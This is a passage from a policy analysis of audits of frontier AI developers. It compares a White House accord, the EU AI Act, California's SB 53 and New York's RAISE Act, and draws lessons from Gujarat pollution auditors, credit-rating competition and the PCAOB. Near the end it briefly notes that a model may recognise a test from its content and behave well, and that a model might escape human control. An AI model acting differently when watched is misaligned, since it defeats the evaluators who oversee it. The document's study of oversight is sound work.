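For now the gap probably has little effect on competition, because the accord requires so little that a company doesn't save much money by staying out. The gap would matter more if the commitments became expensive. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models alongside its own, and Amazon does the same with Anthropic's. If an audit delayed an OpenAI release by three months, Microsoft could offer the same customers its own unaudited models.

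The accord should have the largest effect on the signatories that had done the least. Rugaber and colleagues note that some of its steps are things the signatories already did or had promised. Anthropic and OpenAI already had evaluators working inside them, and Google and Meta had taken part in METR's pilot. SpaceX and Nvidia are therefore a better test of the accord's effect. If either had no plans in September to hire an auditor with access to internal models but hires one in December, the accord would be the most obvious explanation. xAI has much room to improve, since its last grade in the AI Safety Index was an F.

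### What binding law requires

The law in Europe, California and New York has penalties, but it requires less outside checking than the word "binding" might suggest.

| Instrument | Developers covered | Outside assessment | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | An auditor or evaluator of internal controls | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Outside evaluation of models under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
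| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The company describes how it uses outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law does not require outside testing. Its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice to the provider.

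The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. A company that signs it commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its model as part of the risk assessment. The company is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for suitable evaluators early on, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

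Even for signatories, this is closer to an evaluation than to an audit of the organisation. The evaluators test a model, and the company doesn't have to let them check how it makes decisions. The full report goes to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents don't show whether it complies. The company doesn't choose those experts and risks a fine if it turns them away.

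SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and reports on new models must describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that uses outside evaluators very little can comply by disclosing that.

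SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks has more force. If a developer promises annual audits in its framework and then skips one, California's attorney general can sue. Before SB 53, breaking such a promise would mostly have embarrassed the company. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

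New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. It differs mainly in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and in creating a new office within the state's financial regulator.

The size of the penalties matters more than the legal status of the duty. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, California's highest penalty for one violation, about every 18 minutes. The EU's highest fine for the same developer would be $900 million. If regulators caught half of all violations, the European fine would deter a shortcut worth up to $450 million, and the Californian one a shortcut worth up to $500,000. Repeated violations could raise the Californian figure, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity, but no plausible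 multiple of the penalty would outweigh a three-month lead over a rival.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, contains a clearer legal duty to be audited. Online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. A platform has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to explain what it will do about them, and must publish the audit report within three months, with confidential parts removed. These rules specify when an audit ends and who sees the result, two of the things the White House accord leaves open.

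### Audit duties that legislators dropped

Legislators have tried several times to require audits of frontier developers, and most of those attempts failed or shrank before becoming law.

| Proposal | What it would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53, version of July 2025 | A yearly independent audit from 2030 | Legislators removed the audit in September 2025, before the final vote |
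| RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025 | A yearly independent audit | Legislators removed the audit before passing the bill in June 2025 |
| European Parliament's version of the AI Act (2023) | Assessment of foundation models with the involvement of independent experts | The final law made outside testing optional; the Code later restored part of it |

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 had little to do with audits. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 as a narrower law, mostly about disclosure. Amendments come without stated reasons, but Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed SB 1047, and an audit duty was one of the more demanding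 parts he could still drop.

In Europe, the pressure came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, without sanctions at first. They worried about burdening European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American ones. They were applying the race argument to countries, and this weakened a rule that would have bound the American companies too.

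There was also a practical argument against an early duty. If the law requires an audit that hardly anyone can perform, either releases stop or unqualified people sign the reports. The usual remedy is a delayed start. SB 53's dropped clause would have given developers and auditors more than four years to prepare, and auditing firms would have known from the fixed date that customers were coming. The December timetable gives the accord's signatories four weeks, which they can meet because the accord does not specify what the auditor must be able to do.

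State duties may not last, either. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order meant to protect companies from the cost of varying state laws. The Justice Department set up a group under that order to challenge such laws in court. A single federal law would serve the purpose of a universal rule better than a patchwork of state laws, provided its duties were at least as strong.

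### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

In November, Dario Amodei proposed such a law, based on five principles, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier development and impose a speed limit to keep developers short of full recursive self-improvement. This is when AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, and people no longer set the pace. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

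Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The plan would slow developers at particular points and let them work between those points.

The essay also explains more concretely how a race to the top is supposed to work. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. This is the chief executive's own account and is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible because companies compete fiercely for scarce AI researchers.

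The recruiting incentive works best for safety practices that a job candidate can see. A published policy or a well-known evaluator might attract recruits, while a thorough check of internal monitoring logs might never come up in an interview. Candidates also can't easily tell whether the company will keep a practice once it becomes expensive. A legal duty to be audited would cover the parts of safety work that recruits don't see.

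Amodei gives the accord too much credit when he writes that it "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluation across the industry. A company can satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits for a few weeks, and it doesn't guarantee auditors access like an employee's.

OpenAI has wanted a national framework for longer. In March 2025 it proposed that developers work voluntarily with federal agencies and in return be exempt from state AI laws. That August it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's April 2026 blueprint for federal policy, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, develop auditing standards for frontier risks with the national security agencies. Stricter requirements would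 apply only to a few companies and the most advanced models.

The two plans would fit together reasonably well. OpenAI's specifies who would write the standard, which is the accord's biggest omission, and Amodei's would attach consequences to the auditor's findings. The main danger in OpenAI's plan is that Congress could cancel the state laws before the federal standard is ready. If the standard then took three years, large developers would have fewer binding duties in the meantime than they have now.

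Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to put them through a federal testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. At the minimum rate, a three-month violation would bring a fine of about $90 million. That is only about 1% of the $7.5 billion in revenue that the company with $30 billion in annual revenue would take in over the same period. The ban on deployment would matter much more to the company than the fine.

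### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that govern it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often want regulation because it can keep new competitors out.

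This has some merit. Anthropic already has METR evaluators working inside the company, writes long risk reports and employs people to work with evaluators. A law requiring all of that would cost Anthropic much less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. Anthropic would also have a lot of influence over the standard, since few others have tried embedded evaluation on this scale.

The cost of an audit is a weak barrier, though. For a developer at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a basic audit at the top of Brundage and colleagues' range would take 0.12% of revenue, and a deep audit at $5 million a year would take 1%. Any developer that can afford to train a frontier model can afford either one. A waiting period could hurt a challenger more than the cost would, if it had planned to overtake the leader with one very fast generation of models.

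Large developers' past behaviour is mixed evidence on whether they saw audits mainly as a way to shut out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which suggests they did not. But a company that opposes a rule while its position is uncertain can support it once it leads.

Regulatory capture is arguably a bigger risk under the accord than under a law. The signatories set standards among themselves, and each writes its own minimum. US regulators normally have to publish a proposed rule and answer comments, and smaller companies can challenge the final rule in court. If Sacks is worried about large AI companies writing their own rules, the accord that Trump signed makes that easier than a law would.

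The best protection is probably to publish the standard and keep the companies it covers out of the drafting. Legislators could also limit requirements that only a giant company can meet, such as year-round on-site evaluators, to companies whose models are among the most capable.

### The burden on smaller developers

A threshold spares small companies, but experience with financial audits suggests that it should be set carefully. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required American listed companies to have auditors check their internal financial controls, though compliance was delayed for those with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares. Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of that line in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which was part of the law's purpose, but compliance reduced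 the market value of small firms overall.

Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found another drawback of exempting small firms in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009). Some companies near the exemption threshold apparently tried to stay below it by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders.

An AI developer is unlikely to turn down revenue to stay under $500 million, but it might well keep a training run just below 10²⁶ operations or put more effort into methods that the threshold doesn't count. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, because a smaller model can be dangerous if somebody has trained it well for a dangerous task. Regulators could reduce the problem by basing the audit requirement on test results as well as computing power, so that a developer whose small model scored high on a test of bioweapons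 capability would also need an audit.

### Foreign developers

A national rule doesn't bind foreign competitors, so critics say it would only move the race abroad. Suppose the American leader faces the 75-day wait from the example, while a foreign developer six months behind faces none. If each wait delays the leader by the full 75 days, its lead falls from about 180 days to 105 after one generation of models. After three generations, the foreign developer is 45 days ahead.

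These figures are too pessimistic, because the leader can do other work while it waits, and a follower that learns from the leader's releases slows down when those releases are delayed. But the objection gets stronger as the waits accumulate. It is much weaker against an audit alone, which can run alongside development and need not delay anything unless it finds a problem.

The EU applies its duties to any developer that offers a qualifying model in Europe, so a Chinese or American developer has the same obligations as a French one. This approach depends on the developer wanting European customers and having something to lose there. If a foreign company publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, a regulator can fine it but may never collect the money, and cannot recall the copies.

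Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking a safety agreement with it. Export controls might preserve the lead over China that would otherwise shrink during the waits. They may also make an agreement harder to reach by giving China a reason to distrust American proposals to slow down. Verifying compliance with such an agreement would require AAL-4 audits, which nobody has yet carried out.

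### Audits as a formality

New York City already requires audits of AI software used in hiring. Since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool have had to get an independent check for racial and sex bias every year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the results at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or 5%.

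The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is ignoring the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply. Enforcement has also been light. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 in the same companies.

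Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid a duty this way. There are only a few of them, journalists and rivals watch them closely, and the amount of computing power used in a training run is less open to interpretation than the role of a hiring tool. But they could have similar leeway over the content of the audit. A law that required a report without specifying what access auditors get could produce short reports based on whatever documents a company chose to provide.

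Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Liability could make companies less inclined to treat audits as a formality. If a company whose model caused serious harm had to show in court what its auditor had examined, a thin report would do little to help it. Without liability, whether audits are more than a formality depends largely on whether a regulator reads the reports and sends bad ones back. Under the December timetable, only a committee of the company's own board is sure to read them.

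## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the December timetable, each company that signed the White House accord hires its own auditor. Most industries use this auditee-pays arrangement, in which a company chooses its auditor, negotiates the fee and later decides whether to rehire it. An auditor may lose a client by reporting bad news and may gain several by being known for leniency. In the two-firm game, this incentive lowers *q*, the chance that an auditor catches and reports a broken promise, even if the auditor has excellent access and knows what to look for.

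The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed this arrangement for some plants and not for others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor to visit three times, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report.

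Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered these audits unreliable. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

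In 2009 and 2010, the researchers tested a different arrangement, with the regulator's help, in an experiment with 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money |
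| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Rechecks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned the highest rate, and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest rate.

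Near the end of the study, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The rechecks showed that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely placed a plant within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would not attract attention, since 73% of their particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

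The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more pollution, and told the truth more often, at the plants under the new rules, where the client could not fire them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

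About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network Duflo and colleagues belong to, puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

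Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found the plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found pollution at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits raised *q* for every plant, but only plants that also faced a large *F* had much reason to clean up.

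Better auditors alone would have a limited effect on AI developers if a bad report carries no penalty. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a plant. A developer that received an equally honest report under the White House accord would face no formal penalty.

### Which changes mattered

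Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. When they added the accuracy bonus a year later, auditors under the new rules reported pollution levels about 0.26 standard deviations higher. But all of these auditors became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else might have caused the increase.

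The changes probably depend on one another. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, rechecks would be a weak deterrent, because a lenient auditor would still win more business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

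Governments may still adopt only the easy parts. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the study, reports that Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, after the experiment. Software picks the auditor so that officials can't. Four years later the state still had no on-site rechecks. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the scheme but kept letting plants certify themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether Gujarat's partial version works, because the researchers tested only the full package.

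Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the full package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### When rating agencies compete

Another possible remedy is to have more assessors, so that good ones can displace bad ones. Experience with credit ratings suggests that this can backfire when the assessed company chooses its assessor.

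A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to default, and investors can see the rating for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business, but between 1997 and 2007 a third, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth to about a third. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses that difference to examine how the two older agencies responded.

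As Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry grew, the older agencies gave companies in that industry higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so the agency has less to lose by pleasing its current client. Mistakes also take a long time to show, because agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before maturity.

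Other researchers dispute the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports mixed results for government debt. The two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

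Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improves the work of stock analysts. Analysts' income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, and those investors soon find out whether the forecasts were right. By contrast, an AI developer usually chooses the company that assesses catastrophic risk from its AI, and a mistaken reassurance might go unnoticed for years.

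Brundage and colleagues want to increase the number of AI auditors quickly and hold them to strict quality standards, but they warn that companies could shop for favourable auditors. If developers keep choosing their own auditors, every new audit firm gives them another chance to find a lenient one.

### An overseer for accountants

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

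Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, but let companies continue to choose and pay their auditors. It also rejected a proposal, backed by three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to make companies change auditors regularly. Instead, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. The board re-examines a selection of each audit firm's work, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the rest, and publishes the results. These inspections resemble Gujarat's rechecks, but the US system has no random assignment or central pool.

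Some foreign governments barred the inspectors from visiting audit firms in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, among foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began. Countries that let inspectors in may still differ from the others in ways that affect audits, so the comparison is less convincing than a randomised experiment.

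Evidence from inside the United States is weaker. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors had criticised more of their work in that area. But DeFond and Lennox note that earlier research had generally found little sign that inspections improved American audits.

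The board's latest results show how hard it is for outsiders to judge an overseer. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the last drop at about 1 in 14,000, and casts doubt on whether all four firms suddenly became so much better. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and audit firms can challenge draft findings in private before publication.

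Blaming a lax regulator is speculation, because the process is confidential. The audits may have improved. But if outsiders can't tell whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient, the figures give investors less reason to trust the auditors or the inspectors.

### Who funds AI evaluators now

AI assessment organisations mostly rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR accepts no cash from developers, but Anthropic pays for Accenture's work.

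An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access, so it isn't fully independent. A frontier developer can stop inviting an evaluator back, whereas the plants in Gujarat's experiment could not choose a different auditor. Who chooses the evaluator may therefore matter more than who pays, especially when donors cover the cost.

The main proposals for changing the arrangement differ on both points:

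| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What a lenient assessor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most evaluations today | The developer | Donors or the developer | Its reputation |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers together | Future work from the fund |
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer's business, after a large claim |
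| Overseer of auditors | The developer | The developer | Its accreditation |

The businesses that use AI could pay for audits instead. Rating agencies once charged investors for ratings, but it was hard to stop investors from sharing them. Becker and Milbourn cite the observation that the agencies began charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. AI audits would have the same problem, since their conclusions should be public.

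### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Assessors would have to move to a different developer after a set period.

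Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start a voluntary fund to pay for audits. Even $10 million would buy 16 basic (AAL-1) audits at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range, so money would not be the difficulty. But the fund could not make a developer open its systems to an assessor it disliked, and the developer could stop contributing after a bad report. The fund might also be reluctant to embarrass the whole industry, because its income would come from there.

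A law could fix much of this by requiring developers to pay for audits and give auditors access. Gujarat's system worked that way, and its regulator could punish plants that did not submit an audit.

### Licensed verification organisations

Under a different plan, the government would decide which safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to certify that developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters say private specialists understand AI better than legislators do and can update technical standards faster.

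The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers. SB 813, a failed California bill, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

In these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, as AI Frontiers points out. Verifiers would then compete for clients much as rating agencies do. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to discover the leniency. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, a verifier could collect fees for years before anyone learned that its certificates were worthless.

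Legal protection would make this worse, because a developer gains more from finding a lenient verifier when the certificate is worth more. Connecticut's version is safer in this respect, since certification will help a company in court without fully shielding it.

The government could also license verifiers, assign them to developers itself, and pay them from a levy. Under Bova and colleagues' scheme, a private regulator would have to return its fee if officials found that it had missed unsafe behaviour. Either change would remove some of the competition that supporters value, but verifiers could still compete for licences on the quality of their methods.

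### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that accepted a flattering audit would have to pay from its own capital if the model later caused harm, so it would have good reason to choose a strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers would be natural clients for auditors, but they don't recommend a particular way of paying.

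Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, have similar origins. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. But even a bad boiler explosion does limited damage, and an insurer that covers many boilers sees enough accidents to learn which boilers are dangerous.

Neither advantage applies to catastrophic risk from AI. An insurer can lose no more than the cover it sold, just as a developer can lose no more than it owns. If the law required $1 billion of cover, a 1% chance of catastrophe would give an insurer an expected loss of only $10 million, however large the damage. The insurer would have little financial reason to spend more than that to find and reduce the danger. An insurer that underestimates the risk can also charge less and win more clients until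 the disaster happens.

Compulsory insurance would work best for ordinary harms, such as faulty code that damages a customer's business. It could still help with larger harms if insurers required basic precautions that also made a catastrophe less likely.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body would be relatively easy to add to the accord because developers could keep hiring their own auditors.

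That is also its main weakness. Auditors would still want to please their clients, and the overseer would have to catch them doing it. A government could weaken an AI overseer by cutting its budget or replacing its leaders, and the companies with the most to gain from this would be among the richest in the world. Publishing draft findings alongside the final ones would help, because readers could see what had changed after a company objected. METR already does something similar when it publishes separate reviews of a developer's original and revised reports.

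The overseer would also need inspectors who understand frontier AI at least as well as the auditors do. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time as safety evaluators, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Each expert the overseer hired would probably leave one fewer to do the audits.

### Why AI is harder to recheck than smoke

Gujarat's rechecks worked because inspectors could repeat a measurement cheaply and compare it with a fixed limit, which for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If an auditor reported 140 and an inspector found 300 a few days later, the auditor would have to explain the difference. No comparable limit exists for the chance that a model will escape human control, and two honest evaluators with the same evidence could estimate that chance very differently.

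An accuracy bonus could do harm when there is no true value to compare with, because it would reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever did the recheck. An evaluator who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would earn less.

Surprise visits would also be less useful in AI audits than in audits of industrial plants. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution-control equipment only on those days, which an unannounced recheck might reveal. But a model that recognises a test from its content may behave well even if the test is unannounced.

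Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and more firms wanted to take part under the new rules than the researchers needed. A regulator assigning evaluators for AI might have four or five candidates, some specialising in a single kind of risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as it would be with a frontier developer.

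The small number of evaluators can encourage accurate audits, because an organisation such as METR has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to be accurate, even when their clients hire them, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulation.

Some parts of an AI audit are more like measuring smoke, because a second team could repeat them. It could rerun a test of how often a model's safeguards block harmful requests, check computing records for an undisclosed training run, or confirm that customers are using the model that the auditor examined. If the cost were proportional to the work, repeating a fifth of a $600,000 audit would add $120,000. Regulators could start by assigning auditors for these repeatable checks and rechecking their work, and leave judgements about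 a model's hidden aims out of any scheme that pays auditors for accuracy.

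## Whether safety measures help AI to be adopted

Honest audits achieve little if nobody acts on them, and in most places the penalties for ignoring them are small. Many supporters of audits therefore hope customers will provide the incentive, arguing that businesses would buy more AI if they could trust it, and would buy it from the developers they trusted. If so, the safety premium in the two-firm game could be large enough to make care more profitable.

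The claim that safety measures help AI to be adopted seems to be partly right. Businesses pay for AI that keeps their data private and does not damage their systems. There is much less evidence that anyone pays for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

### From assurance to sales

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case that audits help AI to be adopted. They argue that hospitals, banks and other buyers that cannot judge a frontier model themselves wait for an audit that they can all rely on. Such audits would spread adoption beyond the few firms with their own AI experts. Audited developers would win contracts, and their competitors would seek audits to keep up.

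The argument can fail at any of four steps:

| Step | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Buyers hold back because they cannot judge the risk | Doubts about safety stop them more than price or usefulness does |
| Assurance removes the doubt | Buyers believe the assessor, and the assessment covers the product they would use |
| Sales follow | Buyers prefer the assessed product to a cheaper or more capable one |
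| Safety pays | The extra profit exceeds the cost, including any delay, and merely looking safe does not earn as much |

Brundage and colleagues point to aviation as a precedent. Industry leaders backed a 1926 safety law because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without it. Brundage and colleagues also cite the 2008 contaminated milk scandal in China, which made buyers distrust the whole industry for years.

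Jie Bai, Ludovica Gazze and Yukun Wang measured some of the effect of that distrust on exports in *Collective Reputation in Trade* (2022). After the scandal, exports by Chinese dairy firms that had sold no contaminated milk fell by nearly two-thirds, allowing for wider trends. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms that nobody had inspected, presumably because foreign buyers did not trust the inspectors either.

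### What holds buyers back

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports on a US Census Bureau survey of businesses from September 2023 to February 2024. Most of the businesses not using AI said it did not apply to their work. AI could do much less then, so more of the remaining hesitation may now be about risk.

More recently, buyers have complained about cost. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A safety certificate would not help buyers with that problem.

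Chang, Anderson and colleagues, in a post for the technology company Cisco, cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 64% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue had lost over $1 million to AI failures. These companies had adopted AI anyway, and $1 million is less than 0.1% of their yearly revenue. The survey suggests that buyers would like fewer failures, but not that fear of failure stops them from buying.

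Safety probably matters more to buyers of AI agents than to buyers of chatbots, because agents act in a company's systems. A company might readily let a chatbot draft its letters but hesitate to let an agent pay its suppliers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures to do more damage as agents get more access. The analyst also lists slower deployment and lost trust among businesses as risks for Anthropic's investors.

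### How AIUC-1 certifies an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up where two of Brundage's co-authors work, sells certification and insurance for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that legal ambiguity was holding up adoption and that companies needed one clear standard. He compared the idea to crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than carmakers.

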